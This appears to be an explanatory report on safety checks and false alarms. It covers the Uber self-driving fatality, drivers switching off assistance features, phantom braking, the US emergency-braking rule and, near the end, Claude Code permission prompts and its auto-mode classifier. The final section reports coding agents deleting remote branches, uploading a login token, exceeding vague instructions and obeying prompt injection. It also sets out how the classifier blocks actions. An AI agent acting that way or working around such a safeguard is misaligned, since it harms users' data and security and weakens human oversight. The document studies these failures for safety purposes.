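The test car was in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from its left, where there was a wide median. There was no crosswalk. The table uses the data that Uber's system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
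| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
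| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

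The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had already slowed slightly by 1.2 seconds before impact, but the software was slowing it for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The sensors kept detecting Herzberg, but the software failed to predict where she was going. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a *goal* typical of its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without a record of movement, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to calculate a path, it predicted that she would move along the left lane in the same direction as the car. In both cases,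 the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, and the goals it considered for pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the pedestrian's crossing from her movements if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

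*Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a post on the blog 4brad, describes an early report from the news site The Information that the software had classed Herzberg as a "false positive", meaning something it could safely ignore. The NTSB's preliminary report did not mention this, an omission the post describes as strange, and the final report does not support it. For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software tracked a real object but predicted the wrong path for it. Action suppression then applied because Uber had set the same delay for every emergency, whether or not the software judged it to be a false alarm.

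### How much the delay mattered

If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the car would still not have braked hard. At 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software would have immediately sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown. The alert would have come one second earlier, only slightly before the operator looked up anyway.

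Suppose that Uber had also allowed the car to brake just to soften a crash. The car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second (m/s). If it could have reached the maximum deceleration instantly, its speed after 1.2 seconds would have been

19.3 − 7 × 1.2 = 10.9 m/s, or about 24 mph.

But the braking could build up by only 5 m/s² each second. Starting from no braking, this gives

19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 15.7 m/s, or about 35 mph.

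These figures are slightly too simple, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance and so has more time to slow down. Based on the recorded speeds, Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead of the car when the software detected the emergency. The last column of the next table gives the car's speed after covering those 22 metres. The middle row uses the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

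| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed after 1.2 seconds | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|---|
| Builds up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 35 mph |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³ | 27 mph | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 24 mph | 18 mph |

With Uber's original limit, the impact would have been about 4 mph slower and carried about a fifth less energy. The true impact speed might be a few miles per hour lower, because the car was already slowing gently for the turn. A drop to 24 mph would have removed about 60% of the energy. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* reports that Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas also arrived at 24 mph, using the preliminary report's figures of 43 mph and 1.3 seconds, and thought it would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. The quoted estimate does not mention the limit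 on how fast the braking could build up, which would have prevented most of that reduction.

The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. In police tests at the site, it slowed at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, slightly less than the distance available. Avoiding Herzberg would still have required almost perfect braking from the first instant. The software had lost much more time before the delay began, because it detected her 4.4 seconds before it detected the emergency.

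### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using the car's known position and speed and 20 combinations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

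The real system might have done somewhat worse than the simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Real sensors at night might have detected her later. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product worked. The NTSB describes the pedestrian function as working at up to 43 mph and able to reduce the speed by up to 28 mph. The test car was still travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when the brakes would have come on. A reduction of 28 mph would have left it at about 15 mph, not below 10.

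But physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds of up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

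In the simulation, Volvo's system began to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Much of its advantage therefore came from braking hard at once, even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. The NTSB criticised Uber for switching off this protection without fully replacing it. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

The interference between the radars was a real problem, but Uber could solve it. By December 2018 it had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority. Before the crash it had avoided this work by leaving Volvo's system off. In the decision rule, that work would count against keeping the stop on, although it would have been the same however many false stops there were.

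### The operator as the fallback

Uber justified delaying the brakes on the grounds that the operator would intervene. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, calls her the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber expected her to distinguish real dangers from the software's mistakes and intervene if a collision was truly imminent, but the software did not tell her when it had detected a possible danger.

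Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. It also banned hand-held phone use while driving. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe reminded operators of the ban. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

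She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet computer, which operators used to record unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg and that nothing blocked the view. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and begin to respond. According to its figures, full braking had to start about 2 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. That figure seems cautious, since the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, but a driver needs some margin.

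The one-second delay was of little use to a human driver. A driver watching the road would have started braking before the delay began, and one looking elsewhere would have had 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, with no sound to prompt her.

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to supervise the driving and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both tasks to one operator. It said that a new tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB considered the second person a safeguard, because they could also spot hazards and their presence reminded the operator to pay attention. The lone operator also had to look away from the road to record an event.

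Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used interior camera recordings to catch 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. There were probably more cases, because managers usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

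The operator had broken a clear rule, but her inattention was also predictable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and worst when the systems seldom fail. It calls the resulting lapse in attention *automation complacency*. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and every uneventful trip would have made watching the road seem less necessary.

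### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

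The NTSB discussed action suppression and Volvo's automatic emergency braking in its findings, but not in its statement of probable cause. It accepted that briefly delaying a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining that delay with withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, at a time when Uber had also removed other safeguards. It found that withholding the braking and switching off Volvo's system had each increased the risk of testing on public roads. Switching off Volvo's system broke no federal safety standard, because none required automatic emergency braking at the time, even in ordinary cars.

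The NTSB's emphasis on the operator is consistent with its estimate that an attentive driver could have stopped. But Uber designed a system that depended on her attention in every serious emergency, and it did little to check that she was paying attention. The people who made those choices did not walk across the roads where Uber tested its cars, so their s in the decision rule was small. Herzberg bore almost all of the harm and had no say in the decisions.

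### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. It now tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, and had made these changes:

- The software no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber had shortened the delay in stages and tested the effect before removing it.
- The car braked in an emergency even if this would only soften the impact, and the braking could build up four times as fast.
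- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal.
- Each car carried two people again. A camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

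Uber also set up a separate safety department. Before the crash, it had given the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. This supports the view that the failure to predict her path mattered more than the one-second delay. However, Uber ran the simulation after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would have handled an unfamiliar situation.

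Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. If so, the delay was unnecessary, at least under the new conditions. But the cars were now driving on a single short loop at little more than half their previous top speed, so the result does not show how often they would have braked for false alarms at 45 mph in Tempe.

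## Driver assistance in ordinary cars: what drivers switch off and what the rules allow

Uber set its Tempe test car to delay emergency braking by one second. In an ordinary car, the driver often makes this kind of choice and can switch off one warning while keeping another. When researchers checked cars around Washington, DC, in 2016, 93% had the warning for a crash ahead switched on, but only 51% had the warning for leaving the lane switched on.

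### What drivers left on

*Front crash prevention* warns the driver of a likely collision with something ahead. In most newer cars it also includes automatic emergency braking. *Lane departure warning* beeps or vibrates when the car crosses a lane line without a turn signal. *Lane departure prevention* also steers or brakes gently to keep the car in its lane.

Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied cars that customers had brought to dealerships for service. Observers recorded which systems were on, so the study did not rely on drivers' own accounts of what they used. It covered only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

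In the first study, which covered Hondas, all but one of 184 cars had forward collision warning on, but only a third had lane departure warning on (ITS International). The 2016 study covered nine makes at 14 dealerships (WTOP, *Study*, 2017). *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) repeated the exercise with 2,384 cars from six makes between August and October 2023. The table's 2016 figures come from *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (The Day, 2017).

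| System | On in 2016 | On in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Blind spot monitoring | 99% | |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | 97% | |
| Speed warning, visual | | 70% |
| Speed warning, audible | | 14% |

The two 93% figures are only partly comparable because, by 2023, most of the makers had removed the off switch for emergency braking or made the system come back on at each start. The later figure is based on only 293 cars, including Ford F-150 pickups and some Hyundais and Kias. Ford lets F-150 owners switch the system off because they may fit equipment such as a snow plough to the front bumper, and 14% of the F-150s had it off. In 3% of the Hyundais and Kias, the driver had kept the warning on but turned off the braking.

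All the cars in the 2016 and 2023 studies came from one metropolitan area, and people who have their cars serviced at a dealership may differ from other owners. But a separate study cited by Cox and colleagues found much the same gap using data recorders from crashed Hondas, where about twice as many cars had front crash prevention on just before the crash as had a lane departure system on.

### False warnings, annoyance or an easy button

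In 2016 drivers could switch off the lane system with one button press in every model but one, but that can't explain most of the gap. In the 2023 data, lane systems controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, after the researchers allowed for make, age and other differences. Raising the 2016 figure by 15% would bring it only to about 59%. Of the 452 Mazdas with a lasting on/off button in 2023, only 1% had the system off. An easy switch seems to matter mainly when drivers already want to turn the system off.

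False alerts gave drivers one reason to want to turn off lane warnings. Some complained about alerts caused by unclear lane markings, according to WTOP. In a driving simulator, people also liked a lane warning more when it gave fewer false alerts. But many unwanted lane warnings are technically correct. A driver who changes lanes on an empty road without signalling has crossed a line, and the car can't detect that this was deliberate. Lane warnings also sound far more often in normal driving than forward collision warnings. The observers at the dealerships recorded settings, not individual alerts, so their data can't separate false warnings from correct ones that the driver didn't need.

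Annoyance covers both kinds, and there is good evidence that it matters separately from accuracy. In the 2016 study, lane alerts that vibrated were 16% more likely to be on than alerts that beeped. In a large field study of General Motors cars, drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the vibration by nine to one. Lane warnings were on about twice as much in the model that offered this choice as in a model that could only beep. The models may have differed in other ways, but replacing a beep with a vibration does not make the detector more accurate. In the decision rule, it lowers c, the driver's loss from each false stop, without changing the false-positive rate f.

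Front crash prevention also helps drivers more than lane departure warning does. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which collision warning with automatic braking cut the risk of running into the vehicle ahead by up to half, while lane departure warning cut lane-departure crashes by 3% to 11%. Few drivers know these figures, but they can notice whether a system is useful. Lane systems that steered earlier and prevented more drifting were more likely to be on.

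Between 2016 and 2023, the share of cars in the sample that could steer or brake themselves back into the lane rose from 44% to 99%. By 2023, most makers used a vibrating steering wheel for the alert, and slightly over half of the cars had the system's switch in a menu. Hyundai and Kia still relied mainly on beeps, and their drivers switched the systems off most often. The IIHS concluded in *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* that carmakers had largely solved the annoyance problem.

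The rise from 51% to 87% somewhat overstates the improvement, because Mazda and Volvo, whose drivers rarely switch the system off, made up about two-thirds of the 2023 sample. But use of lane departure prevention also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers, so the mix of makes does not explain the whole rise. The 2016 comparison uses small samples of 115 Fords, 38 Hondas and 73 Volvos, according to slides by Wakeman (2025). In 42% of the Fords in the 2023 study, drivers had turned off the automatic steering but kept the warning.

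### Phantom braking

A false lane warning briefly irritates the driver, but false emergency braking, which drivers call *phantom braking*, can cause a crash because the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

On 23 October 2021 Tesla sent a software update to owners who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system that does not make the car autonomous. The next morning Tesla began receiving reports of false collision warnings and false braking, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A communication error in the car could make the software calculate negative speeds for objects when other vehicles were nearby. The car sounded a chime and displayed a message when it braked, but these alerts did not warn drivers behind it.

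Tesla first "uninstalled FSD 10.3", according to NHTSA as quoted in Claims Journal (2021), and then released a corrected version, 10.3.1. The recall covered 11,704 cars according to Claims Journal, and 11,728 according to the recall record in Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021* (2021).

Tesla, like the FAA at Guam, switched off a safety function centrally because of false alarms. The FAA left its inhibition in place for two and a half years, but Tesla's recall began on 25 October, two days after the faulty release, according to the recall record. Tesla had strong reasons to repair the software quickly because sudden braking produces complaints within hours and exposes the maker to a recall, whereas the missing warnings at Guam bothered nobody until the crash.

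Other cases take much longer to resolve. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Truck drivers have also told American regulators that their trucks braked for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. These complaints show that false braking happens, but not how often, because nobody reports the miles driven without it.

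### The American standard for emergency braking

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit emergency braking to nearly all new American cars by 2022, and about 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 had it. But the promise covered only low speeds, and most deaths occur in crashes at more than 25 mph. In May 2024 NHTSA therefore issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which sets minimum performance for cars and light trucks. These are its main limits, from the text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

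| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Warning and braking must work between 6 and 90 mph |
| Pedestrian ahead | Warning and braking must work between 6 and 45 mph |
| Test with a stopped car ahead, driver does not brake | No contact at any speed from 6 to 50 mph |
| Same test, driver brakes about a second after the warning | No contact at any speed from 43 to 62 mph |
| Tests for false activation | Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver |

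Further tests use slower and braking cars, and pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. In the false-activation tests, a car can brake lightly for no reason and still pass, at up to 0.25 g, which takes about 5.5 mph off its speed every second. One of these tests uses a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. It checks for one known cause of false braking and can't measure the false-positive rate on real roads, where a car that doesn't brake for the plate may still brake for the shadow of a bridge.

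The standard also forbids makers to fit a control that would stop the braking from meeting the requirements, with a few exceptions. Police vehicles can have a secure off switch, and the braking may switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, in a mode for towing a trailer, or when another system would interfere with it. The braking must come back on at each new start, unless the driver had left the car in low-range four-wheel drive for off-road driving. Most of the makers in the 2023 study had already removed any switch that turned the braking off permanently, so this part of the standard largely confirms existing practice.

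Banning drivers from switching a system off makes most sense where the driver bears only a small share of the harm (s in the decision rule). NHTSA noted in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that pedestrian braking protects someone outside the car, and doubted that the market would adopt it as quickly as braking for other vehicles. By the agency's estimates, the rule's benefits to society as a whole far outweigh its cost. It expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million.

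### The industry's objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argues that requiring cars to avoid all contact at up to 62 mph is unrealistic and will cause erratic braking. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, in The National Law Review, quotes the group's president, John Bozzella, as saying the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

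Physics gives the second objection some support. A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. On a dry road with *a* at 9 m/s², the system must start braking fully at least 0.6 seconds before the expected impact at 25 mph, and 1.2 seconds before it at 50 mph. That early, the driver may still steer around the obstacle, or the car ahead may still turn off the road. Braking earlier in every such situation amounts to lowering the detector's limit, so it produces more false stops.

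How many more false stops there will be depends on how good the detectors are, and the evidence on that is mixed. When NHTSA wrote the rule, it noted that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the target, even at speeds above those in its tests at the time. However, in preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Both findings concern missed dangers, so neither shows whether cars that brake more reliably would also make the false stops that the industry predicts.

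NHTSA has made only small concessions on the rule's substance. In November 2024 it clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and removed some unneeded wording, but it denied the industry's other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance went to court in January 2025. In February the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still pending in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

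On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement is headlined *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is still a proposal open for public comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a new one. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it evidently considers the industry's objection unresolved.

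### Speed warnings that come back on at each start

The European Union gives drivers more freedom with *intelligent speed assistance*, which reads speed-limit signs or a map and warns a driver who is going too fast. Drivers can switch it off, but it must come back on the next time they start the car. The rules also allow a warning in stages, with a visual alert first and a sound only if the driver does not slow down. The delay before the sound depends on how far the car is over the limit.

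The reset changes what the driver gains from switching a warning off. Suppose that switching it off takes five seconds and each unwanted alert is as annoying as losing two seconds. This example ignores any benefit the driver expects from the warning.

- An alert that sounds once in 20 trips costs 100 seconds over 1,000 trips. If the car remembers the setting, five seconds of effort avoids all of that. If the system comes back on at every start, the driver would have to spend 5,000 seconds to avoid 100, and will probably leave it on.
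- An alert that sounds ten times on every trip costs 20 seconds each time. Spending five seconds to avoid them pays on every trip, so the driver may simply make switching it off part of starting the car.

A reset should therefore work well for emergency braking, which rarely activates, and less well for a speed warning in a country where most people drive slightly above the limit. Another advantage is that drivers can't forget to switch the system back on, whereas guards on the German factory machines often stayed bypassed.

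Evidence on how drivers respond to the reset is thin. Cox and colleagues recommended it to American carmakers, but their data can't show whether it works, because they recorded only systems that remember their settings. The closest case is 254 Mazdas that had both a menu setting that switched the lane system off for good and a button that switched it off for one trip. None had the system off in the menu, but the researchers did not know how often drivers pressed the button, which is probably how a driver who disliked the system would have avoided it.

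In the American data, only 14% of the 763 cars that could give an audible speed warning had it on, although such warnings are usually correct. But many of the drivers who had it off had probably never changed the setting. The manual for a 2017 Mazda gives "off" as the factory setting, and only 2% of the Mazdas in the study had the sound on. In a separate survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible warning on.

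In that survey, about 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, compared with 30% at 1 or 2 mph over. Survey answers may not match what drivers do after a month of beeping, but the observations are consistent with them. Drivers who had the sound on were more likely than others to have chosen a threshold of 10 mph or more. A lenient warning can still be useful. In one trial, a sound at 8 mph over the limit significantly reduced the time drivers spent above that speed.

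A fixed allowance is most dangerous on slow streets. With a 10 mph allowance, the warning on a 25 mph street would not sound until 35 mph, and a pedestrian is much more likely to die if hit at 35 mph than at 25 mph. Cox and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as a percentage instead. At 11% over the limit, the warning would sound at about 28 mph on that street, while a driver on a fast interstate would still have about 8 mph of allowance.

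## AI coding agents: permission prompts that users approve or bypass

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before every file change and command. Users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting an AI model decide by default, blocking actions it classes as dangerous. In the company's own study the model caught dangerous commands far more often than people did, but independent tests have found that it still allows many harmful actions.

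### What a coding agent does and why it asks

A coding agent is an AI agent that carries out programming tasks for a user, such as fixing a bug, one action at a time. It might read one file, edit another, run the tests and read the results. Many of these actions are *shell commands*, typed instructions to the operating system that can delete files, install software or send data over the internet. One wrong command can leak a password, destroy data or weaken a security control, as Wu, Chen and colleagues note in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

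Agents make such mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on harmless but vague instructions for managing software systems. Across different agents and models, they acted on the wrong target or did more than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Agents can also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a file or web page, an attack called *prompt injection*.

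A permission prompt shows the user the proposed command and waits for an answer. It does not check whether the command is dangerous. It appears for every action of the kinds it covers, so f in the decision rule is 1. The detection rate d depends entirely on whether the user reads and understands the command.

### How users respond to the prompts

The March figure below comes from Anthropic's engineering post, and the others come from the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026).

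| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt (March figure) | 93% of prompts |
| Approved a permission prompt (August figure) | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent presented for approval | 39% of plans |
| Wrote a rule allowing shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
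| Started in bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because when nearly all requests are harmless, someone who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

The figure for plans shows that users do object to some of what the agent proposes, but plans and permission prompts are not directly comparable. A user may reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to solve the problem, whereas at a permission prompt the user mostly has to judge whether one command is safe.

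The settings are better evidence, because users had to change them deliberately. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

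Bypass mode can be reasonable in an isolated environment, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only there. Some of the 25% of sessions presumably ran in such an environment, but Anthropic does not say how many.

Users want fewer prompts because prompts take time to answer and hold up the agent's work. Each one takes only a few seconds, but Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Answering 200 prompts at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes. Users can lose more time when the agent has to wait for them. If the first prompt appears two minutes after a user leaves for an hour-long lunch, the agent does nothing until the user returns.

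*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an independent survey, suggests that worrying about the risks does not make people more careful. In the survey, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about an agent leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands, but this concern was not associated with more careful approval. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code is useful, but it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

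The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were, if anything, less careful. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did. The data are self-reported and the sample was only about 200 people, so small differences between the groups may not mean much.

Even a user who reads the prompt may not learn enough from it to decide whether to approve the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the user has to judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If the command runs a script, the user sees the script's name but not its contents.

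### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how often people stop a dangerous command. The testers did coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

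The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

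Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands).

The testers also became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change. The drop in the testers' rate fits the probability matching described earlier. They saw dozens of harmless prompts and at most one dangerous one, and their refusal rate fell towards the low share of prompts that were dangerous.

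The study has serious limits. Anthropic paid for it, chose what to publish and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake could not lose them a week's work or a customer's data. This probably made them less careful than they would be at their jobs, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

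Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The 89% cannot be judged without that number, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if developers at work blocked such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would block about 54% of them, well below the classifier's rate.

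### Damage in real use

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. The user's review of the agent's actions, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), a name for letting an agent do everything without asking. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. (Some reports must fall into both groups, since the two numbers add up to more than 105.)

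These reports confirm that agents have done damage after users stopped using the prompts, but keeping the prompts would not necessarily have prevented it. If the users in the 80 cases had blocked the harmful action at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have avoided about 11 of the losses. The reports also can't show whether damage is more common without prompts, because nobody counted the sessions where nothing went wrong.

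Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode more directly, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained an unrequested action at least about as serious as deleting rows from a live customer database. In auto mode, where the classifier makes the decisions, 2.4% of flagged sessions did.

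However, the users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the sessions with manual approval may have given the agent more opportunity to do serious damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions must be far lower.

### How the classifier replaces the prompt

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The check works as follows:

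1. *Allowed tools.* Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It also lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Rules that would allow almost any code to run have no effect in auto mode, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the classifier.
2. *Edits within the project.* The agent can change most files in the project folder without a check. Programmers usually keep a history of these files, so they can review the changes and undo them.
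3. *Fast filter.* Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. It first answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. *Slower check.* If the filter flags the action, the classifier goes through the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions never get this far, which saves time and money.
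5. *Refusal.* If the slower check confirms the block, the action does not run. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
6. *Return to a person.* After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code starts asking the user again.

An allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, but not the total. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action that the classifier refused. Unattended agents have no user to ask, so in March, Claude Code ended their runs when they reached either limit. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the refused action still does not run, but the agent keeps working.

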